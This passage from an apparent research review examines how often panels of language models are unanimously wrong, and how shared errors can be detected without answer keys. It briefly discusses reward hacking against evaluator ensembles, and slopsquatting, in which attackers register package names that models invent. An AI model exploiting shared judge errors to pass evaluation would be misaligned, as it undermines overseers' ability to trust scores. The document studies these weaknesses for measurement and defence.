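For four models with *a* = 0.7, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, *k* is 1 and the all-wrong rate is 0.3 × (1.3 ÷ 2) × (2.3 ÷ 3) × (3.3 ÷ 4), or 12.3%. When all four are wrong, the probability that they all choose the attracting answer is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%, so the unanimous-error rate is about 0.8%. If errors were independent, the all-wrong rate would be 0.3 to the fourth power, or 0.81%, and the unanimous-error rate would be about 0.05%, so correlation makes unanimous errors about fifteen times as common.

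Liu compared the formula with the results of a four-model panel on seven benchmarks. A refined version allows several attracting answers and replaces *s*^*M* with a sum of up to six terms, *s*₁^*M* + *s*₂^*M* + ….

| Benchmark | Observed | Predicted, one attracting answer | Predicted, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
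| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Average error | | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |

The refined formula's large overall improvement comes entirely from MMLU-Pro, where wrong answers cluster on several of up to ten options. On the other six benchmarks, both formulas are off by about 0.9 percentage points on average, which is a lot when most of the observed rates are below 4%. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so a predicted rate of 1.6% amounts to half a problem, and observing none is no evidence against the prediction. OlympiadBench is more informative because it has 674 problems. The panel was unanimously wrong on about 27 of them, while the refined formula predicts 15 and the simple one 3. Questions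 that mislead every model would produce such an excess, but so would faulty answer keys or grading.

Liu measured *r* and the attraction of wrong answers on the same questions whose unanimous errors the formula then predicts, which explains part of the fit. Two other tests are more demanding. In the first, predictions of the majority's accuracy were just as good when Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks. In the second, on another panel with two stronger models, predicted unanimous-error rates were off by 1.4 points on average, although Liu again measured the formula's inputs on that panel.

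A more basic limitation is that the factor *s*^*M* treats each wrong answer as a separate draw with the same attraction on every question, so it shrinks towards zero as models are added. The formula therefore leaves out questions that lead every model to the same wrong answer. Suppose that on half of the questions every erring model gives the same wrong answer, and that on the other half no two of them do. The average attraction is still 0.5, but the unanimous-error rate for the four models above is half of 12.3%, or about 6.2%, instead of 0.8%. A unanimous answer is then right 89% of the time instead of 98.5%. With nine models, the unanimous-error rate would be 3.5%, compared with the 0.014% given by the formula.

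The smooth spread of difficulty has a similar effect. On yes-or-no questions, *s* is 1, since there is only one wrong answer. If *n* models already agree, one more agreeing model multiplies the odds that they are right by

(*ak* + *n*) ÷ ((1 − *a*)*k* + *n*)

This is greater than 1 whenever *a* is above one half. Under Liu's assumption about difficulty, each additional agreeing model therefore makes the shared answer more likely to be right, however strongly the models' errors are correlated. Higher correlation makes each increase smaller. With *a* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, an answer that four models agree on is right 80% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors were independent and 70% for a single model.

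A common cause can undermine unanimity as evidence even when the error correlation is very low. In the first example, with *c* = 0.02 and no easy questions, each model is right 78.4% of the time and the error correlation is 0.074. With the same accuracy and correlation, Liu's assumption about difficulty leads to very different conclusions.

| Models in full agreement | Right, with a common cause | Right, with smoothly varying difficulty |
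|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 98% |
| 9 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | more than 99.99% |

Gorbett and colleagues show that for two models, the error rates and the correlation between errors determine exactly how often both are wrong. Chen proved that for three or more models, these quantities do not determine how often all of them are wrong. An operator who knows only how accurate the models are and how strongly their errors correlate therefore cannot tell which column of this table applies. That depends on whether there are questions that every model gets wrong, and the operator can find out how many only by counting unanimous errors directly.

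### Users who take their advisers to be independent

People who consult several AI advisers usually know even less than that operator, because they see only the verdicts. Sasahara and colleagues examine Condorcet's theorem from the user's position. They call a panel visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side. As independent advisers join, the majority becomes more reliable, but visible splits also become more common. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a split about 61% of the time.

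If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, splits become more common than correct majorities as the panel grows. With advisers who are right 70% of the time, this first happens at a panel size of fourteen. A user who takes every split as a sign of failure would then often reject good advice. Some loss of confidence is still justified, because the majority of those fourteen advisers is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

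Unanimity carries the opposite risk, that people rely on agreement more than the evidence warrants, which Sasahara and colleagues call over-trust. If the fourteen advisers were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 140,000, and following it would be reasonable. To see how correlation changes this, they simulated advisers whose hidden scores on each question are correlated, with an adviser being wrong when its score crosses a threshold.

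| Correlation between hidden scores | All fourteen advisers wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 question in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 66 |

At a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen advisers are right on about one question in five, and a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. A single adviser is right only 70% of the time, so unanimous agreement still deserves more trust than one opinion. But a user who assumed the advisers were independent would underestimate the risk of a wrong unanimous verdict by a factor of about ten thousand. The simulation probably understates the danger where some questions mislead every adviser, because it varies difficulty smoothly and includes no such questions.

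Sasahara and colleagues did not test how people respond to unanimous AI advisers, but they cite two related studies. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), people received advice from several AI advisers. A single dissent made them conform less, while wider disagreement confused them. In an experiment by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), also called *Too good to be true*, participants judged a situation in which signals could be correlated, so that too much evidence pointing one way could mislead them. They performed poorly, and groups did little better than individuals. Sasahara and colleagues report that participants often treated correlated signals as independent. This is the mistake that leads to over-trust, but the signals in the experiment were not advice from AI models.

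## How often unanimous answers are right

In theory, a unanimous answer can be either more or less trustworthy than a split vote, depending on how many questions are easy for every model and what share of the models have the same blind spot. Several studies have measured how often unanimous and split votes are right.

### Nine judges, vote by vote

Kohli's nine judges, models from 2024 and 2025, gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and that label was right on 90.9% of them. On the 681 pairs where the judges split, the panel's label was right on 63.1%. Across all the pairs, the average judge was right on about 68% and the best judge on 71.8%. A unanimous label was therefore much more likely to be right than the panel's label on a split pair, or than any single judge's labels overall.

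The gain in accuracy comes from identifying the kinds of questions that each judge usually labels correctly. When all nine judges give the same label, each is right exactly as often as the panel, so the other eight votes cannot improve any one judge's answer.

The table compares the panel with Kohli's simulated independent judges, for votes that used at most two of the three labels.

| Vote | Pairs | Majority right | Majority right if judges were independent |
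|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower with a single dissent than with full agreement, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance with this many pairs. The small rise from 7–2 to 6–3 votes could easily be chance. On the remaining 111 pairs, all three labels got votes and the panel's label was right 54% of the time.

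In this panel, the majority answer was right less often when one judge dissented than when all the judges agreed. This fits the case where many questions are easy for every judge and a shared influence often fails to affect one or two judges. If blind spots always affected every judge, a lone dissent would instead be a sign that the majority was right.

Unanimous judges were still wrong far more often than independent judges would be. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges who all agreed would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, while the real judges were wrong about once in 11. Assuming independence overstates accuracy even more for split votes, by 21 percentage points for an 8–1 vote and 36 for a 7–2 vote, compared with 9 for a 9–0 vote.

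"Right" here means matching the human majority, which was sometimes narrow. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs with the most disagreement among annotators, and only 5 from the third with the least. On those 51 pairs, an average of 35% of annotators chose the panel's answer, so many of the unanimous errors are readings that a sizeable minority of people share. On the 334 clearest pairs, the judges were unanimously wrong at most 5 times, or 1.5%.

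### Mathematics, science and code

Liu's panel of four models from 2025 and early 2026 provides the best evidence in favour of consensus. Liu reports accuracy for unanimous votes and for votes in which at least three models agreed. The figures for 3–1 votes below are calculated from those two accuracies.

| Benchmark | Share unanimous | Right when unanimous | Right at 3–1 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
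| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 98.5% | 87% | 97.3% |
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 89% | 95.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 92.5% | 78% | 73.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 43.3% |
| GPQA | 13% | 76.9% | 64% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% | 33% | 45.8% |

Here too, unanimous votes were at least as reliable as 3–1 votes on every benchmark. All the unanimous answers on the two AIME contests were correct, but there were only 16 of them. A panel whose unanimous answers were right 83% of the time would still get all 16 right about once in twenty attempts.

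Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 pooled mathematics problems, compared with 6 on the 198 GPQA questions. But the separate result for MATH-500 implies two unanimous errors, so the zero appears to be a mistake. With either count, the unanimous error rate on the pooled problems is below 1%, though it was about 4% on OlympiadBench, which is also competition mathematics.

On GPQA, unanimity roughly doubled the chance of a right answer, from 37% to 77%, but the panel was unanimous on only 26 questions. An operator who accepted those answers and sent the rest to a person would have saved very little work. The grading program marked two correct unanimous answers as wrong, so 22 of the 26 were right. Grading errors may also have lowered the MMLU-Pro figures, since an overall score of 45.8% is surprisingly low for models this strong.

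The pattern also held for code. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on about 25 test inputs. All four models' programs agreed on 147 of 164 tasks, and they passed the benchmark's own tests on 95.2% of those tasks. On the other 17 tasks, the majority's program passed 52.9% of the time. The best single model passed 93.3% of all the tasks, so a user who already knew which model was best would have learned less from the vote.

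Agreement can also help choose among several attempts at one problem. Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem and compared three ways of picking one. The panel method picked the solution whose answer the most panel members had reached on their own. Self-consistency picked Qwen's most frequent answer. In the third method, Qwen scored its own solutions from 0 to 10.

| Benchmark | Panel agreement | Self-consistency | Qwen's own scores | Best possible choice |
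|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.6% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 96.6% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 35.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, the panel found a correct solution whenever the twelve included one. It also matched or beat four models trained specifically to grade solutions. Swapping in newer panel members, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results.

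Some of this gain comes from the other models being better than Qwen at the problems. To remove that effect, Liu compared mixed panels with repeated samples from the same models, so that voters in both groups were equally accurate on average. Mixed panels were clearly better only on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, where they scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

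Liu also used agreement to select training examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, wrote solutions to 6,000 school mathematics problems, and Liu trained it on the solutions that matched the consensus of three other small models. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points. Selecting solutions by the known answers raised the score by 5.5 points, and selecting them by the model's own most frequent answer raised it by 1.5. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the other models' consensus did no better than the model's own most frequent answer (8.5 points against 9.0), and the known answers gave 10.5. Liu ran each version once, so differences of about a point mean little.

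### Repeated samples from one model

Much of the evidence against trusting agreement concerns a single model that keeps giving the same answer, which is often a weak signal.

For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course gave GPQA questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in April 2025, and collected 50 answers to each question. In 77% of the results for the largest model, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, only slightly more often than across all the model's results, where it was right about 48% of the time. Agreement was a more useful signal for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was told to reason step by step. Its majority answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed.

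Some of this self-agreement depended on the position of the answer. A separate test presented the options for 48 questions in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. When all fifty samples are "C", the agreement may therefore partly reflect that option's position.

Self-agreement is also much less reliable on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, eight samples from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, agreed immediately on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical examination benchmark, and those unanimous answers were right 86.6% of the time. On a set of expert-level medical questions, where the model did little better than guessing, only 21% of its unanimous answers were right. The reliability of unanimity measured on one task may therefore not hold on a harder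 one.

### A second opinion from another model

Comparing answers across models can reveal mistakes that one model repeats. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that answered 71% of them correctly, and compared two ways of predicting which answers were wrong. The first measured how often Qwen gave its most common answer when sampled 100 times per question. The second counted how many of two larger 2024 models, Mistral-Small-22B and Gemma-2-9B, gave the same answer as Qwen.

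Ali scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Asking the two other models scored 0.774. Drawing the 100 samples scored 0.653, although it took about 22 times as much computation. Asking all 23 other models in the study scored 0.758, no better than asking two.

The choice of models mattered a great deal. Averaged over all 253 pairs, the score was 0.671, not significantly better than that of the 100 samples. Agreement with two large models also beat repeated samples for three of the four other small models Ali tested. The exception was Phi-3-mini, for which agreement scored 0.801 and repeated samples scored 0.809. The comparison uses one benchmark, and Ali added it as an afterthought to a different study.

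Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same kind of benefit for longer written answers. They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. When one model kept giving the same answer, the others disagreed with it more if that answer was wrong. Adding this disagreement to the usual self-consistency score improved the selection of answers to withhold.

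In Liu's test on AIME 2024, mixed panels chose the right answer more often than repeated samples did, but the size of their majority was a worse guide to whether that answer was right. The mixed panels scored 0.10 to 0.13 lower on the measure Ali used. Liu's and Ali's tests differ in too many ways to say why their results don't match. However, Ali's best results came from using larger models to check a smaller one, and the larger models' greater knowledge may have helped as much as their being different.

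The small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also gives a rough idea of how reliable agreement between models from different developers is. The Claude models were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from late 2025 and 2026. GPT-4.1 agreed with each of them on 48% to 63% of the 46 questions. It gave the same wrong answer as Haiku on 10 questions, as Sonnet on 10 and as Opus on 6.

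These figures imply that an answer GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model was right between 55% and 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 alone was right about half the time, so agreement with another developer's model gave more reason to trust its answers. Agreement gave a Claude user less added reason for trust, since Sonnet alone was right on 63% of a nearly identical set of questions. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On at least one of those, all four chose D and the answer key listed B, so the key may be wrong.

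### Forecasts and matters of interpretation

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make the broadest case against polling models. They used five open models from 2025: Gemma 3 4B, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question.

In one test, five models answered 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions about events that took place after their training data ended. Individual answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Majority votes among a single model's answers were right 45% to 54% of the time, and pooling answers from the five models did no better than chance. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

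These figures cover every forecast, including those with split votes. If the unanimous forecasts had been much better than chance, the split ones would have had to be worse than chance for the average to be 50%. That would be odd, so unanimity was probably of little use here.

This is plausible because no model could have learned the outcomes. Models often agree about past events because they all learned what happened, but agreement about future events can only come from similar reasoning or habits. The test does not show that stronger models would fail too, particularly if they had access to the news. For the plain vote, these models were prompted for a single word.

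On factual yes-or-no questions, polling one model repeatedly made little difference to accuracy. Single answers were right between 61% and 80% of the time, depending on the model, and so were majority votes. The results on a set of common-sense statements are harder to interpret. Single answers from gpt-oss-120B were right 65% of the time, but its majority vote was right only 41%. Unless there was a scoring fault, this can happen only if many of the wrong majority votes were close.

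Agreement can also mislead when a task calls for interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read tutoring conversations and classified why a school student had gone wrong in mathematics. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. If the models had departed from the human labels independently and in no particular direction, their agreement with one another would have been only about 0.3, so they evidently shared a way of reading the conversations that differed from the human one. Their agreement was a poor guide to what the human reviewers would say, but with 100 conversations and labels that are a matter of judgment, this does not prove that the models were wrong.

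### Questions that earlier models had already failed

The most dramatic result in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study comes from Humanity's Last Exam. They selected its 35 yes-or-no questions and report that taking a vote gave the right answer on only two (5.7%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Individual answers were right 10% to 28% of the time, so voting lowered accuracy. Taken at face value, the result would mean that people should believe the opposite of whatever the models agree on.

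The way the exam's questions were chosen explains most of this. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question proposed for *Humanity's Last Exam* on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024, got it wrong. If the question had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview also had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could stay if only one model answered it correctly, since that might be a lucky guess.

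The 35 yes-or-no questions counted as questions with exact answers, so the stricter rule applied. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong must agree. A panel of models from three developers had therefore already been unanimously wrong on all 35, according to the answer key.

Suppose a panel of language models answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is unanimous on 700, getting 665 (95%) of those right.

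| Panel's vote | Questions | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 665 | 0 |
| Split | 300 | 0 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 35 | 35 |

The panel's unanimous answers were right 95% of the time on the original questions. The filter removes every question the panel unanimously got right. It also removes every question that split the panel, because one side of a split on a yes-or-no question must be right. Only questions that every model got wrong remain, so the same panel now scores zero. A newer panel that repeats nine in ten of the old panel's mistakes would score 10%, and its unanimous answers would almost always be wrong.

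If the 2024 models had failed these questions by bad luck, the 2025 models would have done about as well on them as on other questions of that kind. They did far worse, so whatever misled the earlier models probably misled the later ones too. Three of the five later models came from OpenAI and Google, which had also made models used in the filter. But Alibaba had no model there, and single answers from its two Qwen models were still right only 21% and 28% of the time. Faulty answer keys could also explain such low scores. If the key is wrong and every model gives the right answer, they are all marked wrong and the question passes the filter. Physicists who reviewed the exam's physics questions removed 86 of 202 as faulty, so this may be a common problem.

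The 5.7% therefore measures how persistently models fail questions that earlier models got wrong, not how often a unanimous answer is wrong on questions that weren't selected this way.

The same reversal can happen outside benchmarks. Suppose a panel checks insurance claims and customers appeal against its unanimous decisions. If customers appeal mainly when the panel was wrong, mistakes will make up a much larger share of the appeals than of the original decisions. A similar panel reviewing the appeals would tend to repeat those mistakes, so its agreement with the first decision would be no reassurance.

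### Software packages that five models invent

Attackers can search for mistakes that models share. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that anyone can download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone publishes malicious code under the invented name and waits for people to follow a model's advice.

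Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models ran in April 2026, and in November Churilov looked up the doubtful package names in the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist.

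The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and 104 of these came from all five. Those 104 were less than 5% of the names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model mentioned an invented name, or 42%. Programmers are therefore most likely to meet the names that every model invents. A malicious package registered under one of these names could reach users of models from four developers, though outsiders cannot register all of them. Four of the 104, for example, belong to a section of the JavaScript registry that one organisation controls.

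A name counts as shared if each model produced it at least once in its roughly 40,000 answers, possibly in reply to different requests. The figure does not measure how often a second model would invent the same name as the first when given the same request, so it is not a unanimous-error rate.

Models from the same developer did not invent especially similar package names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented, or 34%. Anthropic's two models shared 18%, among the lowest of any pair. Churilov suggests two possible causes for the shared names but tests neither: many public tutorials call a package by an informal name, and models may apply a naming pattern where it does not hold.

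Correct answers can easily look like shared errors. Churilov's earlier count wrongly included 26 Python names that appeared only in correct code, because the name used inside a program differs from the package's name in the registry. Removing them was the largest single correction to the list.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one had carried malware. Only one of the 25 was among the 104 names that all five models invented, and that package was empty. At least 23 other names that the models recommended had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

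Looking up a package name in the registry reveals an invented package, whereas a second model might approve it. But the lookup stops working once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists.

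## Detecting shared mistakes without known answers

The simplest way to find out how often a panel is unanimously wrong is to test it on questions with known answers. But people often use a panel because they have no such answers, or because producing them would cost too much. Researchers have therefore developed label-free methods, which need no known answers, and others that need only some labelled data. All of these methods face the same obstacle, which is that five yes votes look the same whether the right answer is yes or no.

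### Why the votes are not enough

Some statistical methods estimate accuracy from agreement alone. The best known, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, starts from the majority answers and estimates each voter's error rate from how often that voter disagrees with them. It then gives more weight to the more reliable voters and repeats the process until the estimates settle. The method assumes that, given the right answer, voters err independently of one another.

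A simplified version shows why this assumption matters. Two independent judges who are each right with probability *a* on yes-or-no questions will agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of them. If they agree on 82%, *a* must be 90% (or 10%, if the judges are usually wrong). Now suppose the judges are independent and 90% accurate on four-fifths of the questions, but a blind spot makes them both wrong on the rest. Each is right only 72% of the time, yet they agree on 85.6% of the questions. The formula overestimates their accuracy at 92% because it counts the extra agreement as evidence of skill.

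Gorbett and colleagues tried Dawid and Skene's method on their 15 open models, which judged whether claims were true. Two models cannot err together more often than the better one errs, so their shared error rate should not exceed the lower of their two estimated error rates. It exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 comparisons. The method did worst on film reviews, where 51 of 78 pairs of models exceeded the limit.

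No other calculation on the same data would remove the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges that give scores. Each score is the answer's real quality plus an error common to all the judges and an error specific to one judge. Suppose three judges score an answer 8, 8 and 9. Its quality may be about 8, or it may be 5, with every score about three points too high. Lowering the quality and raising the common error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so we cannot separate the two from the scores alone.

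Disagreement between judges reveals only their individual errors. If the common error has variance *C*, each judge's own error has variance *V*, and there are *J* judges, then

variance of the error in the average score = *C* + *V* ÷ *J*

average disagreement = *V* × (*J* − 1) ÷ *J*

With four judges and *V* = 1, disagreement averages 0.75 whatever the value of *C*. But the variance of the error in the average score is 0.25 when *C* is 0 and 1.25 when *C* is 1. Two panels can therefore show the same average disagreement while one has five times the error variance of the other.

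To measure the shared error, an operator needs outside evidence of quality. A single stronger judge is a poor choice because its mistakes look like mistakes by everyone else. If it scores an answer two points too low, all the other judges appear two points too generous. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the answer exactly and a judge from outside the panel.

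Assumptions can replace outside evidence. *CARE* (2026) recovers quality from judges' scores by assuming a particular structure for the influences the judges share. This is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's proof, which applies only without such assumptions. But the estimate's accuracy then depends on how well the assumed structure matches the real one.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

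One way to get more information is to ask more questions. Gorbett and colleagues use this to look for false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Rearranging the formula for error correlation gives its rate, where *p* and *q* are the shares of false claims that the two models accept and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

false agreement = *p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

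Every quantity on the right requires known answers. To avoid needing them, Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. One pair consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake.

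But a model can accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip, and it looks just like a correct pair of answers. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The test certifies these 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. The certified rate, here 6%, is called the "consistency floor" because the actual rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

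The same answers barely limit how high the true rate of false agreement could be. If the two models accept a claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no tighter range is possible without further assumptions, because in every pair where the models agree on just one claim, that claim could be the false one.

The 15 models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. On four tests, the floor appeared to catch most false agreement, but many models tended to answer yes to almost everything and so accepted both claims. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by making it harder for an answer to count as yes.

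| Test | Certified, before correction | Certified, after correction | Both models flipped, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements | 98% | 78% | 1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 29% |
| Whether one text implies another | 71% | 30% | 27% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 85% | 45% | 17% |

The percentages are shares of all false agreement. In the remaining cases, one model accepted both claims and the other flipped. These cases do not count as certified, because the second model might have accepted the true claim, but the first model's contradiction is still visible. An operator who had a person review every pair with any contradiction would therefore miss only the joint flips. On these figures, that would catch 71% to 99% of false agreement, though people would also have to review many correct answers.

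Consistent errors escape detection. If two models share a firm misconception, each will accept the false claim and reject the true one. More of a model's mistakes will be consistent if it is trained not to contradict itself, so a low floor could mean either that the models share few errors or that their shared errors go undetected.

The method also requires the claims in each pair to contradict each other. "The river flows through France" and "The river flows through Germany" are both true of the Rhine, so a model that accepts both is right. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from existing datasets, whereas an operator would have to write them. The researchers suggest extending the test from two models to a panel, where unanimous acceptance of both claims would show that every member shares an error, but they have not tried this.

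### Asking the same question in another form

An operator can also ask the same question in different words. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. When they don't know what a program's output should be, they check how several outputs relate to one another. For example, a program that detects the mood of a sentence should give the same result after someone replaces a word with a synonym. If the result changes, the program has a fault. As the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the relation is only a necessary condition for correctness, so an unchanged answer may still be wrong.

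*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Some relations require the answer to stay the same after a paraphrase, and others require it to change, as when the tester swaps the two people in a one-way relationship. The models failed 18% of the time on average across 36 relations, and up to 80% on individual ones. Some of these failures are false alarms, because a paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning.

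Charts can avoid this ambiguity. For *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) wrote a program that draws the same data in eight visual styles, so the right answer is known and stays the same in every picture. Three small vision models from 2024 and early 2025 each answered 1,050 questions about the charts. The share of a model's eight answers that agreed predicted whether it was right, with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.91. On this measure, which Ali also used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement among eight answers to one unchanged picture scored 0.06 to 0.16 lower.

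The choice of variation matters more than the number of variations. Changing the software library that drew the chart altered the models' answers more than twice as often as any other change of style, after allowing for chance variation. Khanbayov and Kurban discovered this partly by accident, when a space in a folder's name stopped one of their two libraries from working and every chart came from the other. Agreement then looked like a worse signal than the models' own token probabilities for all three models. After they fixed the fault, agreement was better for two models and about equal for the third. An operator who tests a panel with superficial rewordings could get similarly misleading results.

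Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when agreement across versions guarantees a right answer. Suppose that on any question, the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1 ÷ *L* of a model's wrong answers. No wrong answer can then make up more than 1 ÷ *L* of all the model's answers, so any answer with a higher long-run share must be right. When wrong answers always divide evenly between two options, *L* is 2 and any share above 50% is enough.

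In their test, the median *L* on questions with a wrong majority was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. But half of those questions had a lower *L* and would need a higher threshold. If all the wrong answers are the same, as they always are for yes-or-no questions, *L* is 1 and even full agreement guarantees nothing. Measuring *L* also requires known answers, so the guarantee works without them only if a value measured on one set of questions also holds for another.

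These studies tested one model at a time, but the method extends to a panel. If every model answers yes to a question and no to an equivalent version of it, the panel must have made a shared error on one of them. The method misses errors that don't depend on the wording. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* gives some idea of how common these are, because each participant wrote their own instructions for the model, though the questions themselves stayed the same. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one participant on 50% of the science questions, and on 28% it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. More than half of the questions with a confident error therefore produced one under every set of instructions tried, although on average only two or three participants tried each question.

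Asking the same question again reveals less. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further answers all repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. One of these repeated mistakes was a false account of where the ambulance originated. The models often repeated the same misconception in different words.

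Agreement across versions also stops being a useful check if developers train a model to produce it. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of their models on its own majority answers and then tested it on chart types it had not seen in training. In all five runs, its answers agreed more often than before, while the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 percentage points.

### Reading the models' internal states

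A model's answer contains only part of the information the model computes. While processing text, the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether a claim is true. They need some claims with known answers to train the probe, but they can then use it on claims whose answers are unknown. They also need access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet usually do not provide.

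Gorbett and colleagues built two kinds of probe for each model, one based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other on logistic regression, a standard classifier. Using the first kind in place of the models' answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, almost entirely because the probes made fewer mistakes. The part of false agreement due to the individual error rates, *p* × *q*, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation hardly changed (4.0% to 3.7%), so the probes' mistakes were no more independent than the models'.

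The probes' shared errors were also harder to catch by checking for contradictory answers to opposite claims. On the three tests with longer texts, such contradictions revealed only 5% to 39% of the shared errors. One reason is that Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers.

They also used the probes to test whether it helps to pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen.

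| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, average-difference probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, average-difference probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families made errors less correlated but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, the rate of false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with the logistic probe, and still 9.8% against 8.9% with the other probe.

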